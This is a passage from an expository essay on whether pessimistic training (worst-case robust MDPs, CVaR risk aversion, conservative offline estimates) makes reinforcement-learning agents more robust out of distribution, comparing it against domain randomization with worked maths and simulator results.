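# Does training for pessimism make learned agents more robust out of distribution?

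## What pessimistic training is and what counts as out of distribution

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to receive more of a numerical reward. Most methods aim for the best average result under the training conditions. Pessimistic training either gives bad cases more weight than their frequency warrants or scores uncertain options below the best estimate of their value. Researchers propose it mainly where failure has serious consequences, as in robotics, driving and health care. They hope that an agent trained on bad cases will also cope with conditions it never met in training. It may not, because somebody had to choose the bad cases and may not have anticipated those conditions.

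In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) set a simulated robot called the hopper the task of walking 20 metres. The hopper is a standard test robot with one leg and three motorised joints. The environment is the simulated world, including the floor and the robot's own body. The policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into joint movements. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward collected in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. The training distribution is made up of the environments that supply the training episodes.

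In the simplest version of the experiment, that distribution was a single environment with a floor friction of 0.8. Policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, succeeded there in 85.54% of episodes. When friction varied between 0.5 and 1.1 in both training and testing, along with motor power and body density, success fell to 39.68%. Three other tests used conditions outside those seen in training, including frictions as low as 0.2 and as high as 1.4, and the combined score across them was 10.36%.

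### Three things called pessimism

Suppose a designer wants to protect the hopper against a slippery floor. Write J(π, p) for the average return of policy π in an environment that behaves according to p. Pessimism about the environment starts from an uncertainty set U, a collection of possible environments, and judges each policy by the least favourable of them:

*maximize over π the minimum, over all p in U, of J(π, p).*

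For the hopper, U might contain every friction from 0.5 to 1.1. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a more abstract set that contains all environments whose behaviour lies within a fixed statistical distance of the training simulator. Finding the true minimum usually takes too much computation, so many methods approximate it by training an opponent, a second network that disturbs the robot and gains whatever reward the robot loses. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate how this approximation can go wrong with a robot that walks east while its opponent supplies a side wind. If the opponent settles on a north wind, the robot can learn to push against it and may become unstable once the wind is gone.

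Pessimism about one's own estimates answers a different difficulty, which is most acute in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. It has to estimate the return of actions that the data seldom or never contain. Some of those estimates will be too high by accident, and a procedure that looks for the highest estimate will tend to find exactly those. The remedy is a conservative value estimate:

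*maximize over π the estimated return minus a penalty that grows where the data are thin.*

This objective does not address changes in the environment. The penalty is needed even if the floor has the same friction in the dataset and in use. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where both problems occur together, because the dataset came from a simulator that differs from the real machine. Its method is pessimistic both about errors in its estimated model and about differences between that model and the real environment.

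Pessimism about chance is ordinary risk aversion. Even in an environment that the designer knows perfectly, some episodes turn out worse than others through luck. The usual objective here is conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

*maximize over π the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes.*

For a continuous return, *Return Capping* (2025) defines CVaR as the expected return given that the return is at or below its α-quantile. At α = 1, CVaR is the average return, and as α shrinks it approaches the minimum return. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that CVaR is also the average under a worst-case reweighting of the outcomes, which connects risk aversion to worst-case planning.

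An example from *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) shows the difference between the last two. An agent chooses a number as its action and receives one reward. It has a dataset of past attempts and a set of models fitted to them. Maximizing the average prediction leads to the action 1.0, which lies outside the data. Among the actions the data cover, 0.4 has the best average, but its outcomes vary widely. Maximizing the 10% CVaR of the predictions leads to −0.35 instead. Avoiding 1.0 is pessimism about estimates, because the models disagree there for lack of data, while avoiding 0.4 is pessimism about chance. A single objective produces both because Rigter and colleagues compute the CVaR over model disagreement and random variation in outcomes together.

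The objectives can also rank policies differently. Suppose there are two hopper policies, one with a long stride and one with a short stride, and ten episodes, each at a different friction and with no other source of variation.

| Policy | Returns in ten episodes | Average | 20% CVaR | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 100 in eight episodes, then 20 and 20 | 84 | 20 | 20 |
| Short stride | 80 in eight episodes, then 50 and 10 | 70 | 30 | 10 |

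The long stride has the better average and the better minimum, but the short stride has the better 20% CVaR, which is the mean of the two worst episodes. The two pessimistic objectives, CVaR and the minimum, therefore lead to opposite choices. Because the episodes differ in friction, both objectives reflect pessimism about the environment. If all ten episodes had the same friction and differed only in random gusts of wind, the same calculations would have measured aversion to chance.

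### Domain randomization as the control condition

Domain randomization trains an agent on environments with randomly varied properties and maximizes the average return over them:

*maximize over π the average, over p drawn from a chosen distribution, of J(π, p).*

Under domain randomization, a hopper would meet a new friction in each episode. The method is not pessimistic, because it gives no extra weight to the frictions the agent handles worst. But worst-case methods commonly train on varied environments too, and an agent that has seen many frictions will probably do better on an unfamiliar floor than an agent that has seen one, whatever objective each was trained on. Comparing a worst-case method with an agent trained in a single environment therefore can't separate the effect of pessimism from the effect of variety. To show that pessimism itself helps, the worst-case method has to beat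 domain randomization over the same environments.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) makes this comparison with an algorithm that samples many versions of the hopper and learns only from the worst fraction of its episodes. Setting the fraction to 100% turns the algorithm into domain randomization. Over a grid of test conditions, a policy trained in a single environment had a mean return of 1710 and a 10th percentile of 414. Training on varied environments with the average objective raised these to 3224 and 1354. Learning from the worst 10% of episodes gave 3063 and 2848. The whole gain in the mean therefore came from variety, and the pessimistic objective slightly reduced it. At the 10th percentile, the pessimistic objective added more than variety had. Its advantage was much smaller at the 5th percentile, where the return was 1618 with the pessimistic objective and 1198 with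 the average one.

Leaving out the control, domain randomization, can reverse a conclusion. Kim and Sreenath had a simulated quadrotor carry a load on a cable along a set path, and tested it with a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances than in training. Plain PPO crashed in 40% of episodes. Two older worst-case methods crashed less often, EPOpt in 16% of episodes and an agent with a learned opponent in 25%, but neither did better than domain randomization, which crashed in 12%. The crash rates are based on only 20 episodes, so the gap between 12% and 16% means little. Kim and Sreenath's own method, which shifts weight towards bad environments and bad outcomes within them, had no crashes, so it does show an advantage over the control.

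How well domain randomization works as a control depends on the range its designer picks, and a poor choice can make any method compared with it look better than it is. When Vinitsky and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, on frictions from 0.1 to 0.9, domain randomization scored 3864 on conditions from that range, while training with no variation scored 5659. The policy had become good at low frictions at the expense of the rest, which can happen because domain randomization optimizes average performance. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization was the most robust method they tried.

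*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a policy trained across a wide range of dynamics may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave conservatively even on the standard robot. Conservative behaviour alone therefore does not show that a policy was trained with a pessimistic objective. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that the best coverage depends on the task and the algorithm, so more variety is not always better.

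### Three levels of shift

Reinforcement learning has no agreed definition of "out of distribution". *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) separates two cases. The agent may reach a state it rarely met in training while the environment stays the same, or the environment may respond differently to the agent's actions. Conservative value estimates address the first case, and worst-case objectives address the second, where it matters how far the test environment departs from the training environment.

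Suppose a hopper's training varied only friction, between 0.5 and 1.1. A test at 0.73, a value that did not come up in training, is interpolation because it falls within that range, while a test at 1.3 is extrapolation. A test with a heavier torso is an unmodelled shift, because training never varied mass. The label depends on the training as well as the test, so for a hopper trained only at a friction of 0.8, any other friction is an unmodelled shift, although Packer and colleagues count it as extrapolation.

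New combinations of familiar values fall in between. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. If a test sets both to 0.5, the agent has seen each value in training but never the two together. The survey calls this combinatorial interpolation, and such tests are harder than plain interpolation.

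The later sections label results this way because a paper can report "generalization" after testing only interpolation. For example, in Procgen, a widely used set of video games, the standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 generated levels and test it on the full distribution those levels came from. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 generate at least part of their content from random seeds. When researchers control only the seed, they can test only interpolation. Success at interpolation gives limited assurance about the other levels of generalization. Domain randomization can help when the real system falls within or near the trained variations, but it doesn't guarantee success in arbitrary conditions beyond them.

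Tests of unmodelled shift are more demanding, and they need the control condition just as much. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper policy with torso mass fixed and with friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied, then tested it with different masses. The policy worked across a broad range of masses, though the range was wider when training also varied mass. They compared the policy only with one trained in a single environment, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the worst-case objective from the effect of training in varied environments.

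A value outside the training range does not guarantee a harder test. Kim and Sreenath trained a simulated two-legged walker on frictions of 0.8 to 1.2 times the standard value and tested it from 0.5 to 1.5. Their curves are flat above 1.0 because the frictional force no longer changes, so the tests between 1.2 and 1.5 do not measure extrapolation even though they fall outside the training range.

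It also matters which part of the environment changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five possibilities: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its hardware or software executes the policy, how the world responds to actions, and how rewards arise. It cites results for a half-cheetah agent that scored 5751 in its training conditions. The score fell to 901 with noise in the agent's observations and to 3790 with noise of the same numerical size in its actions. The two kinds of noise may not be equally severe, but if a claim of robustness doesn't specify what changed, readers can't tell which of these scores is relevant.

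### Measuring robustness

Studies measure robustness in at least three ways: the average return under the shift, the worst return under the shift (often approximated by a low percentile), and the size of the drop from training conditions. These measures can rank the same methods differently. In the quadrotor experiment, EPOpt followed the path slightly better than domain randomization, with an average error of 13.9 cm against 14.6 cm, but crashed slightly more often. The error figures exclude flights that crashed, so they leave out the worst outcomes.

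The size of the drop is the most misleading of the three, because the success rate of a policy that does badly everywhere can't drop much. Packer and colleagues combined EPOpt with A2C, another standard learning algorithm, and obtained an average success rate over six tasks of 2.46% in the default environments and 2.35% in extrapolation. Plain A2C dropped from 78.14% to 63.72%, so it looks less robust by this measure even though it succeeded far more often in both settings.

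A policy can lose less performance from one set of conditions to another and still score worse on both. On the hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues found that training against a single opponent gave an average return of 1094 on one set of altered conditions and 913 on a second, held-out set, a drop of 17%. Domain randomization fell by 39%, from 2662 to 1636, but still scored much higher. The size of the drop is useful when, for instance, a buyer needs assurance that a policy will perform in service much as it did in testing. The survey of zero-shot generalisation recommends reporting the drop in addition to the score under shift, and notes that a policy acting at random is likely to show no drop.

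If a pessimistically trained agent beats the control on a sound measure, its training objective may have supplied harder or more varied examples. The objective may also have acted as regularization, a pressure towards simpler, smoother or more random policies that helps regardless of why it was applied. Or the agent may have learned caution, meaning that it behaves more safely specifically when the situation is unfamiliar, for example by slowing down, declining or asking for help.

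## What the mathematics guarantees

Mathematical proofs support several claims for pessimistic training, but each theorem assumes something about how the deployment environment relates to the training environment. How much an agent gains out of distribution depends on whether that assumption holds.

### The robust Markov decision process

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a model with states, actions and, for each action in each state, a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. Ordinary planning treats these probabilities as known. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy may be very sensitive to them and that practical estimates are often far from accurate. Their remedy, which Iyengar (2002) also proposes in *Robust dynamic programming*, is to replace each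 distribution with a set of possible distributions.

For each state s and action a, the set P(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that the designer considers possible. Together these sets form the uncertainty set. The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return over the uncertainty set, and the best robust value that any policy can reach from state s, written V(s), satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

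*V(s) = the maximum over a of the minimum over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′) under p ].*

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. To solve the equation with the minimum, a program starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as its next guess, and repeats. Iyengar proved that each round multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so every starting guess leads to the same answer. The minimum adds little computation for well-chosen sets.

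Suppose a hopper earns 2 for a long stride and 1.5 for a short one, earns nothing after it falls, and discounts with γ = 0.9. On the training floor it stays upright with probability 0.95 after a long stride and 0.97 after a short one. A policy that always takes the same stride, with reward r, is worth r / (1 − γ × the probability of staying upright). That is 13.8 for long strides and 11.8 for short ones, so ordinary planning chooses long strides. If the uncertainty set allows probabilities from 0.80 to 0.98 for long strides and from 0.95 to 0.99 for short ones, the worst-case values are 7.1 and 10.3, so the robust policy takes short strides.

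The equation is valid only if the uncertainty is independent across states and actions, an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity. The distribution an imagined adversary picks for one state and action must not restrict its choices for any other. Real uncertainty is rarely this independent. Suppose the hopper has to walk down a corridor and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. The wind can oppose it on the way out or on the way back, but not both. Because the two trips involve different states, independent uncertainty sets allow a headwind both ways, and the robust policy prepares for this impossible case.

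This assumption also lets the environment change from moment to moment, whereas a real floor usually stays the same. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short early version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the problem with a fixed environment seemed hard to solve, so they used the changing one as an approximation. Iyengar showed that a stationary policy, which always treats a given state the same way, has the same value in both versions. The wind in the corridor remains a problem, since the adversary can still fix a different wind for each leg. Iyengar also noted that the best policy against a fixed but unknown environment is not stationary. An agent that learns the wind's direction as it goes can do better than the solution of the robust Bellman equation.

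### Inside the set and outside it

If the true environment is in the uncertainty set, the policy's true expected return is at least its robust value, because the robust value is the minimum expected return over the set. In the example, short strides have an expected return of at least 10.3 on every floor in the set.

The guarantee does not extend to floors outside the set. Suppose a floor has gaps that only a long stride clears, so that the hopper stays upright with probability 0.9 after a long stride and 0.5 after a short one. Short strides are now worth 2.7, about a quarter of their value inside the set, and long strides are worth 10.5. The robust policy does far worse here than the ordinary one. No theorem about the original set rules this out or gives its probability.

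How would a designer know that the true environment is in the set? One answer uses data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds the set from a history of observations, as a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability. Iyengar does this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution q departs from another distribution p:

*D(q‖p) = the sum over outcomes x of q(x) ln[ q(x) / p(x) ].*

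The divergence of q from p is zero when the two are equal and large when q puts weight on outcomes that p makes rare. Iyengar's set contains every distribution within a certain divergence of the observed frequencies. This limit, the set's radius, comes from a standard result in statistics. With ten possible next states, the radius for 95% confidence is about 0.085 after 100 observations of a given state and action, and about 0.00085 after 10,000.

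The shrinking radius makes sense for sampling error, but it doesn't protect against a change of floor. All the observations come from the training floor, so with enough of them the set shrinks around that floor and excludes every other. A designer who expects different floors has to decide how different they might be, and can't determine that from the training floor's data alone.

### Risk aversion as worst-case planning

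An agent can also be pessimistic about chance, and here the mathematics gives a second route to the same kind of guarantee. Take an agent that values an amount of money x at −exp(−αx), where α > 0 measures its risk aversion (this α is unrelated to the fraction in CVaR). Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble raises the gamble's worth by exactly that sum, however rich the agent is. The worth of a gamble X is its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent considers equally good:

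*certainty equivalent = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)], with E the average under the true odds p.*

The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives an identity that turns this into a worst case:

*−(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)] = the minimum over q of { the average of X under q + (1/α) D(q‖p) }.*

On the right-hand side, an adversary replaces the probabilities p with probabilities q, chosen to lower the agent's average. The change incurs a penalty of 1/α per unit of KL divergence, which is added to that average.

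The proof needs only the definition of the divergence. Write Z for E[exp(−αX)], and let t be the distribution that multiplies each probability p(x) by exp(−αx)/Z, which tilts the odds towards low outcomes. Substituting t into the definition gives, for every q,

*the average of X under q + (1/α) D(q‖p) = −(1/α) ln Z + (1/α) D(q‖t).*

Only the last term depends on q. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when q = t. The adversary therefore does best by choosing t, and the minimum is −(1/α) ln Z, the certainty equivalent.

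For a 50/50 bet on $100 or $0 with α = 0.01, the average of exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 and exp(0) = 1 is 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about $38. The tilted chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.368 / 0.684, or about 27%, so the tilted average is about $27. The divergence of the 27/73 odds from even odds is about 0.111, so the adversary's penalty is 100 × 0.111, or about $11. Adding the $27 average and the $11 penalty gives the same $38.

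| α | Certainty equivalent | Tilted chance of winning | Tilted average | Adversary's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $48.75 | 47.5% | $47.50 | $1.25 |
| 0.01 | $37.99 | 26.9% | $26.89 | $11.09 |
| 0.1 | $6.93 | 0.005% | less than 1 cent | $6.93 |

The more risk-averse the agent is, the smaller the penalty the adversary faces for changing the odds. The adversary can barely change them when the agent is nearly risk-neutral, but it makes the win almost impossible when the agent is very risk-averse.

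Robust methods often limit the adversary's divergence instead of penalizing it, so the adversary may choose any q with D(q‖p) at most ε. Kim and Sreenath use the formula for this case, which Iyengar also derived. The worst average within the limit equals the maximum over η of −(1/η) ln E[exp(−ηX)] − ε/η. For the bet with ε = 0.111, the maximum falls at η = 0.01 and gives $38 − $11 = $27, the tilted average from before. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) describes the same correspondence, in which the penalty weight is the Lagrange multiplier for a given limit.

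The budget that a given α corresponds to depends on the gamble, however. With α at 0.01, a bet that pays $10 or $0 corresponds to a budget of only 0.00125, while one that pays $1,000 or $0 corresponds to about 0.69. A fixed degree of risk aversion thus guards against large changes in the odds when the stakes are high, but gives almost no protection when they are low. Training an agent to be risk-averse should therefore make it less robust in small decisions than in large ones.

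The identity yields a guarantee when the odds change. Because the certainty equivalent is a minimum over all q, the average under any particular q is at least the certainty equivalent minus (1/α) D(q‖p). If the chance of winning the $100 falls to 40%, this lower bound is $36, and the actual average is $40. The bound weakens gradually as the odds move away from those in training, whereas an uncertainty set either contains the new odds or doesn't. A risk-averse agent chooses the gamble with the highest certainty equivalent, so it also chooses the one with the best bound of this kind.

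The adversary can only reweight outcomes that have some probability under p. If q gives weight to an outcome that p excludes, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Risk aversion can prepare a hopper for more frequent slips if the hopper sometimes slipped in training. But if its motor never failed in training, motor failure contributes nothing to the objective at any value of α.

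For sequential decisions, *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) connects risk-sensitive planning with robust planning in which the adversary is penalized for departing from the training probabilities. The result covers a broad class of risk measures, each with its own penalty. For the exponential formula above, the penalty is the KL divergence.

CVaR has a matching form with a different limit on the adversary:

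*CVaR over the worst fraction k = the lowest average of X when the adversary may multiply each outcome's probability by anything from 0 to 1/k, provided the probabilities still add up to 1.*

The adversary does the most damage by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by the full factor until they total 1, and removing the rest. The expected return is then the plain average of the worst fraction. In the earlier example of ten equally likely episodes, the short stride's two worst returns were 50 and 10. With k = 20%, the adversary can raise the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.5, for an average of 30. For the bet on $100 or $0 with k = 80%, it can raise the chance of losing from 0.5 to 0.625, for an average of $37.50.

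Chow and colleagues proved the version for sequential decisions in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises the result as an equivalence between planning for CVaR and robust planning against multiplicative changes in the probabilities. The limit of 1/k applies to the whole episode. With k = 20%, an adversary that makes an early slip five times as likely cannot then make a later one more likely. The changes at different steps are therefore no longer independent, which the robust Bellman equation needs them to be, and planning for CVaR generally requires the agent to track extra information about the episode so far. The shared limit also prevents every step from going as badly as possible, which independent sets allow. Like the exponential formula, CVaR does not cover outcomes whose original probability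 is zero, because multiplying zero by five still gives zero.

### Thin data in the same environment

Offline reinforcement learning has its own guarantee. Jin, Yang and Wang proved an influential version in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021), and its core is a short argument. Suppose that each policy π has an estimated return and an error margin e(π), and that with high probability every estimate is within its margin of the truth. The pessimistic learner picks the policy with the highest estimate minus margin. Its true return is at least that score, which is at least the score of any other policy π′, which in turn is at least the true return of π′ minus 2e(π′). Taking π′ to be the best policy gives

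*shortfall from the best policy ≤ 2 × e(best policy).*

In the sequential version, e is the expected total penalty that the best policy would incur during the task.

The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and poor coverage of bad policies does not loosen it. Suppose a dataset holds 2,500 trials of action A, with an estimate of 5.0 and a margin of 0.1, and 25 trials of action B, with an estimate of 5.5 and a margin of 1.0. Subtracting the margins gives scores of 4.9 and 4.5, so the learner picks A. If A is the better action, the bound on the shortfall is 0.2, although the learner loses nothing. If B is better, the bound rises to 2, but the actual shortfall is at most 1.6, because the margins put B at no more than 6.5 and A at no less than 4.9. A learner that picked the action with the highest estimate would have no comparable guarantee.

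All of this concerns sampling error. The margins measure how uncertain the estimates are for the environment that produced the data, and the proof compares policies in that same environment. Blanchet and colleagues observe that ordinary offline methods implicitly require the data to come from the real environment. If the floor becomes slippery after data collection, A may be worth 2 instead of 5, yet its score remains 4.9. More data from the old floor makes the problem slightly worse, because it shrinks the penalty on A further. The penalties direct the agent towards familiar actions, but the theorem does not address whether those actions are safe on a new floor.

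### Adding a margin for change

Blanchet and colleagues' "double pessimism" deals with thin data and a changed environment together. Their algorithm first forms a confidence region, containing the models of the training environment that are consistent with the data. Around each model P it then places a set Φ(P) of altered environments. It scores a policy by

*the minimum over P in the confidence region of the minimum over P′ in Φ(P) of the policy's return in P′.*

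More data narrow the confidence region but don't change the size of Φ(P), which the designer chose. Blanchet and colleagues bounded the gap between the learned policy's worst-case return and the best worst-case return any policy could achieve. In the cases they analysed, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded episodes, so four times as much data halves it.

The theorem also requires more of the dataset, which has to cover the states that the optimal robust policy would visit in every altered environment. If the hopper never crouched on the ordinary floor where the data was collected, but a slippery floor would force it to crouch, the coverage condition fails and the theorem gives no bound. Some of the bounds are also very loose. When Φ(P) uses the KL divergence, the general result contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, which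 is absent from the result for total variation, another measure of distance between distributions.

*Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness* (Zhang, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of pessimism in a single learning rule. After each recorded step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus two penalties. The penalty for limited data falls as 1/√n with the number of visits n. The penalty for a changed environment is the radius of the uncertainty set multiplied by a measure of how much the value varies between states, and it does not fall with n. It is zero if all states are equally good, since it then doesn't matter where a changed environment sends the agent. Ordinary conservative value estimates do not include this second penalty.

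A related framework allows several training environments. In *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) consider an agent with plentiful data from several source environments and none from the target. They look for a proxy, a score that for every policy is no higher than its true return in the target, and then choose the policy with the best score. By essentially the same argument as in the offline case, the chosen policy's return falls short of the best policy's by at most the largest gap between score and true return. A less pessimistic proxy therefore gives a better bound, as long as it never exceeds the true return.

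When there are several sources, placing an uncertainty set around each one, wide enough to include the target, gives several valid lower bounds on performance in the target. The highest of these is also valid, and it is the tightest. One of the proposed algorithms therefore uses the highest of these pessimistic estimates at each step. A source that is unlike the target tends to give a low estimate and so be ignored, whereas an ordinary average would let it pull the policy in the wrong direction.

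The framework needs a known upper limit, or radius, on the distance between the sources and the target. An experiment with a can-collecting robot shows how much the results can depend on this radius. The robot can search, which brings a large reward if it finds a can and a large penalty if its battery runs out first, or it can wait for a small reward. Searches succeeded with probability 0.85 to 0.9 in the seven source environments, but only 0.1 in the target. Methods without pessimism learned to search and did badly in the target, while the pessimistic methods learned to wait. The designers had set the radius to 0.8, the largest difference between the success rates in the sources and in the target. Domain randomization over these sources could not have revealed the danger, because searching worked well in all of them. The pessimistic methods did better because the radius carried information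 that the training data lacked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that domain randomization may do better when such prior knowledge is inaccurate.

### The case for averaging

If deployment conditions come from the same distribution as the training environments (pure interpolation), the policy with the best average return in training also has the best expected return in deployment, by definition. Pessimism can then improve the worst results but cannot raise the mean. This agrees with EPOpt's results on the hopper, where learning from the worst episodes raised the 10th percentile of returns and slightly reduced the mean.

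An average return also limits how bad the worst case can be, though only loosely. If returns cannot exceed 100 and the hopper averages 95 over ten equally likely floors, it earns at least 50 on each. If it averages 84, it could earn zero on one of them. Zhang and colleagues note that guarantees for domain randomization in a particular target environment generally require strict assumptions about how the environments are structured.

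A more favourable analysis comes from control theory. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the linear quadratic regulator, a benchmark problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. The designer estimates the system's unknown parameters from N experiments, and the paper compares three ways of using that estimate. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control protects against the worst-case parameters in a confidence region around it. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a distribution of parameters, here a uniform one over the same region.

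With enough data, the bounds on excess cost over the ideal controller fall as 1/N for certainty equivalence, domain randomization and robust control, but with different constants. The constants for the first two are within a fixed multiple of the best that any method can have. This best constant is a sum over the directions in which the parameter estimate can be wrong, each weighted by how uncertain the estimate is in that direction and how much an error there raises the control cost. The bound for robust control replaces the sum with its largest term multiplied by the number of parameters. If only one of ten directions matters, the robust bound is ten times as large. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that robust control really is less efficient because it prepares for the worst direction, but they have not proved a matching lower bound.

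With little data, robust control can do better. In one example from the study, a system's state grows by 5% per step without control, but the estimate puts the growth at 1%. The certainty-equivalent controller reduces growth by about 4.2 percentage points per step. That would stabilize the estimated system, but the true state still grows by about 0.8% per step and eventually runs out of control. A robust controller designed for a suitable range of growth rates that includes the true one stabilizes the system. Fujinami and colleagues prove that robust control can need much less data than certainty equivalence before its bound applies.

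In their simulations of a three-dimensional linear system, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, and domain randomization then improved faster than robust control. The theory does not yet explain why domain randomization did well with so little data, because the proof requires more data than for certainty equivalence. A plausible reason is that an unstable system has infinite loss in this problem. If the controller fails on any appreciable part of the sampled region, the average loss is infinite too, so minimizing the average already rules out the worst failures. A hopper that falls, however, loses only the reward from the rest of the walk, so optimizing the average will allow some falls in exchange for speed. The result for linear control may therefore overstate how much protection averaging gives in tasks with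 bounded losses.

Two features of the analysis limit what we can conclude from it about pessimism in general. First, robust control usually minimizes the largest cost, but here it minimizes the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best controller for each system. Second, the true system obeys the assumed linear equations and lies in the confidence region with high probability, so the theorems compare ways of handling estimation error. Fujinami and colleagues leave open what happens when the model itself is wrong, although they consider robustness to wrong models a key reason for domain randomization's success in robotics.

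### The price of a set drawn too wide

Enlarging the uncertainty set extends the guarantee to more models, but it can lower the robust value and never raise it. In the theory of transfer, the bound on the shortfall also grows with the degree of pessimism. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each transition probability its own interval may represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

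Some approximations unintentionally widen the set. A common shortcut is to sample several possible next states and plan for the worst of them. Kim and Sreenath point out that with m equally weighted samples, this amounts to a KL budget of ln m. With ten samples the budget is 2.3, about twenty times that in the $38 example. With a smaller budget, the correct worst case puts more weight on bad samples but keeps some on the others.

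Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, criticise a popular uncertainty set that mixes the training distribution with an arbitrary one. With probability 1 − R the next state follows the training distribution, and with probability R it may be any state at all. A gust can push a real drone to a nearby position, but this set allows it to jump anywhere in one step, including straight to the worst state in the whole problem. In terms of rewards, the value of an action becomes

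*r + γ(1 − R) × the average of V(s′) in training + γR × the lowest V of any state.*

The last term is the same for every action in every state, so it cannot affect which action is best. The agent therefore plans as it ordinarily would in the training environment, but with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − R) instead of γ. This shortens its planning horizon but gives it no particular preference for safe actions. If γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the new factor is 0.891, and the effective horizon falls from about 100 steps to about 9.

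Hwang and Hong's alternative allows the arbitrary part of the mixture to reach only neighbouring states, those that some action can lead to in training. The penalty then varies by location, lowering the value of states beside a cliff but not of those far from it, which gives the agent a reason to keep its distance. The guarantee is also narrower, because the set excludes gusts strong enough to carry the drone further than any training transition did.

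The widest possible set allows every next state after every action. Under the robust Bellman equation, all actions then have the same worst-case future, and only the immediate reward distinguishes them. If the hopper could stay upright with any probability from 0 to 1 after either stride, it would value a long stride at 2 and a short one at 1.5, and would go back to the long strides it had learned to avoid under moderate pessimism. This gives reason to doubt the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the widest set still avoids decisions with severe consequences. They suggest it as a fallback for designers who know nothing about how similar the source and target environments are.

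## Simulator experiments that change the physics

In a simulator, researchers can set the friction of a floor or the weight of a robot's torso to any value, then train a policy with some values and test it with others. Most of the evidence on pessimistic training comes from such experiments. They can show how a policy behaves outside its uncertainty set, where the theorems give no guarantee.

### Learning from the worst episodes

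EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, is a procedure that wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw an environment at random from the chosen range and run the current policy in it for one episode.
2. Repeat this with a newly drawn environment each time, until there are, say, 100 episodes.
3. Rank the episodes by return, keep the worst fraction (for example the lowest ten) and discard the rest.
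4. Update the policy with the ordinary algorithm, using only the episodes that remain.

EPOpt's stated aim is to maximize the average return over the worst fraction of environments, but it ranks single episodes. An episode can go badly because the floor is slippery or because the robot was off balance at the start. EPOpt therefore mixes pessimism about the environment with pessimism about chance, and the latter remains even when every episode takes place in the same environment.

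In the original 2016 hopper experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that this objective more than doubled the 10th percentile of returns compared with domain randomization, but slightly lowered the mean. They ran both versions themselves. Packer and colleagues later tested EPOpt independently, on more tasks.

### An independent test on six tasks

Three of the six tasks have discrete actions, such as pushing left or right: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar) and swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot). The other three have continuous actions: holding a pendulum upright (Pendulum) and making each of two simulated legged robots (HalfCheetah and Hopper) walk 20 metres.

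Each task came in three versions. The fixed version used standard physical values. The random version drew new values for each episode from a range around the standard ones, and the extreme version drew them from just outside that range. For the hopper, motor power was 0.75 in the fixed version, 0.60 to 0.90 in the random version, and either 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 in the extreme version. Every agent trained for 15,000 episodes on one version and was then tested for 1,000 episodes on each of the three.

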